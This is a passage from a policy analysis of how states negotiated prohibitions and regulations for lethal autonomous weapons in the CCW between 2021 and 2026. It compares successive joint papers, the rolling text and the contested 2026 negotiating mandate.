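France had been more specific at an informal meeting in June. Varella and Pytlak (2022), in *Building a foundation to protect humanity*, report that France cited measures from the GGE's 2019 report, including controls on how a weapon can engage, its geographical scope, the operator's role and deactivation. These measures overlap heavily with human control. At the same meeting, Article 36 argued that states should frame limits on area and duration as legal rules, not just as ways to reduce risk, even if they apply them case by case. The US-led group treated such limits as possible risk mitigation, while the seven states made them part of human control and therefore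 a condition for using the weapon.

Some delegations rejected the whole category. Acheson (2022) reports in *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems* that Chile and Mexico said on 27 July that risk mitigation was the foundation of prohibitions and regulations, not something separate. Pakistan warned that measures to reduce the risk of violations give the impression that armies can use autonomous weapons lawfully, a question it considered open.

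### Changes between the two joint papers

France and Germany had proposed most of these conditions in 2021, often in the same words. The seven states reorganised them and removed several concrete measures.

| Subject | France and Germany, 2021 | Seven states, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National measures | In a separate "operational framework" | Mostly within the conditions |
| Standard of control | "Appropriate/sufficient" | "Appropriate" |
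| Limits in space and time | Under responsibility, and again under human control | Under human control only |
| Legal reviews | States encouraged to join Additional Protocol I or accept the duty to review unilaterally, and to exchange information voluntarily | Reviews required, without these encouragements |
| Committee of technical experts | Monitors technology and hosts the exchange of information | Absent |
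| Diversion to unauthorised users | Rules on production, acquisition and transfers | General reference to safeguards |
| Cyberattack | Measures to increase resilience | General reference to safeguards |
| Weapon exceeds its mission | Deactivation by the operator, self-deactivation or self-destruction, unless technically not feasible | No separate measure |
| Risk mitigation | A separate commitment | A condition for having or using the weapon |

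The sponsors did not explain these changes in the 2022 paper. Dropping the committee removed the only arrangement through which states might have learned about each other's legal reviews. Omitting self-deactivation matters for the fictional munition because a timer or a geographical boundary in its software could stop it without a radio link.

The limits in space and time changed less than the table might suggest, because the 2021 paper already included them in the mission framework under human control. France and Germany had also said that human responsibility "requires" such limits, but the seven states left this out.

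The 2022 paper is stricter in one respect. France and Germany had suggested that states "could agree on a compilation of measures", including deactivation and mission limits. The seven states wrote these measures into the conditions, so a state that ignored them would break its commitment on permitted weapons. They also made risk mitigation a condition, although they had removed most of its content.

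### What "appropriate" leaves to each state

Chile and Mexico, along with the sponsors of the proposals for a new protocol, preferred "meaningful human control". "Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", which reappears in the expert group's later phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The choice of adjective matters less than who decides whether the control is adequate. Under the joint papers, each state decides this for itself, and also judges when assurance is "sufficient", which modifications are "substantial" and whether deactivation is feasible.

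Some flexibility is justified because a ship defending itself against missiles on the open sea and a munition circling near a town need different limits. Germany likewise holds that the necessary level of control depends on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities, according to the Lieber Institute. But two governments could send the same munition over the same valley, one for 40 minutes with a radio link and the other for two hours without one, and both could call their control appropriate. Chile and Mexico warned in July 2022 that relying on national measures would lead to a fragmented approach. France was more comfortable with such measures and in April had supported a code of conduct that would lead to national policies, according to Reaching Critical Will.

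States could narrow this discretion without setting one figure for every weapon. Most of SIPRI's experts found an attack problematic or even impermissible once it combined two or more unpredictable elements, such as target recognition based on machine learning and the possible presence of civilians. Bruun suggests limiting such combinations and notes that the CCW already does this for other weapons. Its protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, prohibits air-delivered incendiary attacks on military objectives within a concentration of civilians. The seven states proposed no comparable rule for autonomous weapons.

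## How states responded and what the expert group kept, 2022 to 2026

When Germany introduced the seven-state paper in July 2022, most states in the GGE already wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Acheson (2022), in *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward*, reports majority support for two tiers at an informal meeting that April. States agreed much less on what to ban. Switzerland wanted the prohibitions to cover mainly systems whose functioning nobody can understand, whose effects nobody can predict, or whose impact nobody can limit as IHL requires. Austria suggested a list of unacceptable features. Both wanted to ban more than just weapons completely outside human control.

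### The reception in 2022

Russia refused any new rules. According to Acheson, its delegation argued on 25 July that nothing in IHL, the principles of humanity or human rights made autonomous weapons unusual enough to justify "restrictive regimes". Because the group decides by consensus, Russia's refusal was enough to keep both tiers out of any agreed recommendation.

The United Kingdom considered existing IHL suitable for regulating new weapons and wanted a manual on how to apply it. In April the British delegation had also questioned a prohibition, asking what about a weapon, apart from its autonomous function, would automatically make it unlawful. New Zealand answered with the example of the Claymore, an explosive device that the Mine Ban Treaty allows only if a person sets it off by command. The treaty therefore restricts how the device is used without banning the device itself. States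 could treat a drone with several software modes in the same way. This is a good argument for the second tier but a weaker one for banning a whole type of weapon.

The United States and its partners had proposed voluntary good practices in their paper, but according to SIPRI they acknowledged that these did not necessarily exclude a two-tier approach.

### The question of legal form

The seven sponsors did not say whether their commitments should become a treaty. The head of the US delegation repeatedly argued that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on the limits they needed before deciding whether to make them binding. Treaty supporters replied that codifying IHL is one of the CCW's functions. Chile and Mexico wanted a treaty that would go beyond IHL by covering a weapon's whole life cycle and addressing ethics and human rights.

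In April 2022 France supported the US-led code of conduct, which it believed states could adopt that year. France's own second tier relied heavily on national measures anyway. Ireland was willing to work on codes, but only after states had agreed a framework of prohibitions and regulations. The Philippines suggested combining the US-led paper with the road map to a protocol and naming a treaty as the final goal. Adopting a code first would have given states part of the second tier before they had agreed on the prohibition in the first, so treaty supporters had some reason to wonder how much the prohibition mattered to France.

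None of this was settled in July. The chair's first draft of the report covered limits on weapons and the human involvement that IHL requires, but Russia, Cuba and to some extent India objected to most of it. In the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the two tiers are only one item in a list of five options that delegations had discussed:

- legally binding instruments under the CCW
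- a non-binding instrument
- clarity on how to implement existing law
- "an option that prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL"
- no further legal measures

The group endorsed none of the proposals. It kept state responsibility and a reminder that states, and the people who plan and conduct attacks, must comply with international humanitarian law. It dropped human control, limits on missions and any ban. It recommended that states "intensify" their work. The report's annex lists Italy as an eighth sponsor of the joint paper, although SIPRI and France both list seven.

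### Agreement on an outline in 2023

Germany had more success with a broader coalition. On 15 May 2023, it and the Philippines, which had helped draft a protocol, delivered a statement on behalf of 52 states. The statement, *Translating the Progress at the GGE LAWS into a Substantive Outcome* (2023), described "an approach we all share", which paired prohibitions with measures and regulations. All seven sponsors of the 2022 paper signed. So did the United States, the United Kingdom and the other states behind the US-led papers, as well as Argentina, Costa Rica and several other supporters of a new protocol.

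The agreement among 52 states is the best evidence that the two-tier structure appealed to both camps, but they reached it partly by not specifying which weapons to prohibit. They based the approach on compliance with international law and said that delegations used different terms for the human role, "human judgement, control or involvement". They did not mention weapons completely outside human control. Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba did not sign, and any of them could block a text.

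Four days later the GGE adopted its report for the year, *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023). In it, states agreed that nobody may use these weapons if they cannot be used in compliance with IHL. This went little further than the group's 2019 conclusions and did not cover development or production. States also agreed that compliance requires control over the weapons, but did not specify that the control must be human.

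The group kept more of the second tier. It said that, where necessary, states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. The group also encouraged states to exchange good practice on legal reviews, which France and Germany had proposed in 2021 but the seven states had not. The words "where necessary" leave each government to judge when such limits apply, much as the joint papers did.

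In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the group its mandate to formulate elements of an instrument (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2025). *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) lists Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Norway, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain among the states that supported two tiers at that meeting. China said it would support a binding ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons once states agreed on a definition and conditions were ripe.

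### The sponsors' revised plan of 2024

Five of those states, together with France and Luxembourg, submitted a new joint paper in March 2024. The Netherlands was not among them, perhaps because a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, was by then chairing the GGE. France (2024) attached the proposal, in the form of elements for a future instrument, to a submission to the UN Secretary-General. It would prohibit four kinds of autonomous weapon:

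- those that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot distinguish civilians, enemy fighters and fighters who are out of action
- those whose effects cannot be limited, anticipated and controlled as IHL requires
- those operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command
- those that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering

This was a considerable improvement on the 2022 plan. The ban itself would now cover the weapon that cannot tell an army truck from a school bus, which the earlier sponsors had addressed only in their preamble. The seven sponsors in 2024 also explained the phrase "completely outside human control" by reviving France's 2021 definition, which depends on whether a weapon can set or change its own mission. The hypothetical swarm that leaves its bridge to attack a headquarters fits this definition, even if an officer launched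 it. The objection that the first tier would ban nothing is therefore much weaker against the 2024 version.

The sponsors also changed the second tier. They stated explicitly that states are responsible for wrongful acts by their armed forces, a point Cuba had said in 2022 was missing, and named risks such as unintended bias, loss of control and diversion to terrorists. They removed a way to switch the weapon off from the list of human control measures.

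In the same submission, France also supported "the negotiation and adoption of an Additional Protocol to the CCW", which would be a treaty. Two years earlier it had backed a code of conduct. It also revived the idea of a committee of technical experts, which the joint sponsors had left out.

It is less clear how firmly France held to the wider ban. In its working paper of November 2024, France treated weapons acting "without any form of human subordination" as the only ones that cannot comply with IHL, and wanted national measures for all others. This position is close to the narrow ban of 2021. The same month, Germany (2024) promised to keep working towards "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems" within the CCW, and towards regulating the rest, but did not say whether the result should be a protocol.

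### The rolling text of December 2025

In den Bosch worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations commented on it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, records provisional agreement on a set of elements, on the understanding that no part is final until the whole text is agreed.

The definition departs from the French vocabulary. A weapon counts as a LAWS if it finds, chooses and attacks a target "without intervention by a human operator", even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The fictional radar-hunting munition, which France would call partially autonomous, is therefore a LAWS like any other.

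| Point | Seven states, 2022 | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for prohibition | The weapon operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | The weapon cannot be used in compliance with IHL, or its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires |
| Human control | "Appropriate" human control, as a condition for having or using the weapon | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", as a need for compliance with the law |
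| Limits on missions | Objective, types of target, space and time; human approval for substantial changes | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements; no significant change by the system without human intervention |
| Accountability | After-action reviews if feasible, investigations, discipline and, as appropriate, prosecution | Individual accountability and effective mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations |

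The rolling text differs most from the seven states' 2022 proposal in its prohibition. It replaces the phrase "completely outside human control" with the compliance test, which the seven states had put in their preamble. States may not use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, and must refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring one that cannot comply with IHL, apart from small numbers for training and countermeasures. The rolling text adds the ban on transfer and drops the proposed ban on development, although states must take the prohibitions into account when they design and develop weapons.

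The change would affect, for example, a machine that hunted tanks for years without supervision and never hit anything else. The 2022 ban would cover this machine if nobody commanded or controlled it. The prohibitions in the rolling text would not, provided its effects were foreseeable and limited. The machine would still conflict with the clause that human judgement and control are needed, and with the advice that states should operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command. The absence of human command and control had defined the first tier, but requiring them thus became one of several measures in the second.

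These measures are softer in form than those of 2022. States "should" ensure control through them and must take them into account, whereas the seven sponsors had made them conditions for having or using the weapon. But some of the content is stricter. The system must be unable to change its mission significantly without a human, with no exception for technical feasibility, so the fictional munition could not move on to search the next valley by itself. The exception for deactivation is also gone, but self-destruction or self-deactivation can replace a timely shutdown by the operator. A munition with a timer would therefore meet this requirement even if nobody could call it off.

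Another measure is to restrict the use of LAWS to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out targeting people, as Palestine and the ICRC wanted. But the measure is only recommended, whereas they had asked for an outright ban, and governments might well read it more loosely.

The group's wording on accountability is firmer. States "must" ensure individual accountability and effective internal mechanisms for investigation and reporting, and they remain responsible alongside individuals. The text omits after-action reviews, along with their wide exception. The group also partly settled when a software update needs a new legal review, which the seven sponsors had left open. States should review a change if it significantly affects how the weapon finds and engages targets, or its expected effects.

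### Influence and parallel proposals

The evidence that the rolling text derives from the joint papers is mixed. In 2021 the GGE's chair adopted France and Germany's distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons, but by December 2025 it was no longer in the group's draft.

The rule in the rolling text most likely to have come from the Franco-German proposal is the one against significant changes to a mission without human intervention. Both joint papers required human approval for "any substantial modification of the mission's parameters", and the rolling text also uses the term "mission parameters". The similar wording makes influence plausible, but it is not enough to establish who persuaded whom.

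Other similarities suggest different sources. The ban on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit closely matches the joint paper of 2024, but the Europeans may have borrowed this idea from the Americans. The US-led paper of March 2022 had already proposed that states develop weapons so that "their effects in attacks can be anticipated and controlled", a passage that New Zealand cited at the April meeting. The responsible chain of command goes back to language that the whole group had accepted by 2019, and several proposals included limits on targets, area and duration.

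The idea of combining prohibitions with regulations predates the Franco-German proposal. The ICRC recommended a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in May 2021, four months before the date on the first joint paper, and Acheson writes that support for two tiers grew over several years. France and Germany made a clearer contribution politically, by arguing for the structure in a forum where both the United States and the treaty supporters had to accept it. Germany also helped to assemble the 52 states that supported it.

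### From a draft to a mandate

France and Germany then moved towards negotiations. On 5 September 2025 they were among 42 states that said they were ready to start negotiating in the CCW on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The Lieber Institute counts 39 CCW parties behind the statement and notes that the United Kingdom did not join. The signatories endorsed a version of the rolling text from before December and referred to "an instrument", which still left the legal form open.

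Brazil submitted a paper with an updated list of supporters that November. By August 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 supporting states, 66 of them CCW parties. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged the parties to start negotiating a new protocol at the review conference in November 2026.

According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, in den Bosch told the conference's preparatory committee that the GGE had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At the end of the session, Türkiye called the set of elements "a significant achievement" and a solid basis for future work. But Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report "heavily watered-down" and says the two countries chipped away at the text. The December 2025 wording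 is therefore a poor guide to what every state was prepared to accept nine months later.

On 22 October France and Germany, which had sponsored the two-tier proposal in 2021, were nevertheless among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The next day Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft mandate that provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the following two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven other countries had wanted to finish in 2027, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

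Schialer's timetable had a clear majority when the conference opened on 16 November, and halfway through the week the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Russia had already blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold's account of the closed talks shows how the mandate then shrank:

1. By Thursday evening the main parts were in square brackets, the diplomatic sign for disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
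2. On Friday afternoon a compromise appeared for a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing IHL, and to develop further rules "where appropriate".
3. During the night the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about two on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

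Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and delegates heard that its head of delegation had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States had also resisted a binding mandate, though in 2023 it had signed a statement calling prohibitions and regulations a shared approach. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), the CCW's 128 parties will now continue their talks until 2028.

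The three-word phrase removed at half past three summarized the two-tier approach. States can still propose a ban and a set of conditions for the instrument, but they have no agreed instruction to include either. The new verb had already appeared in the 2022 mandate, which asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".
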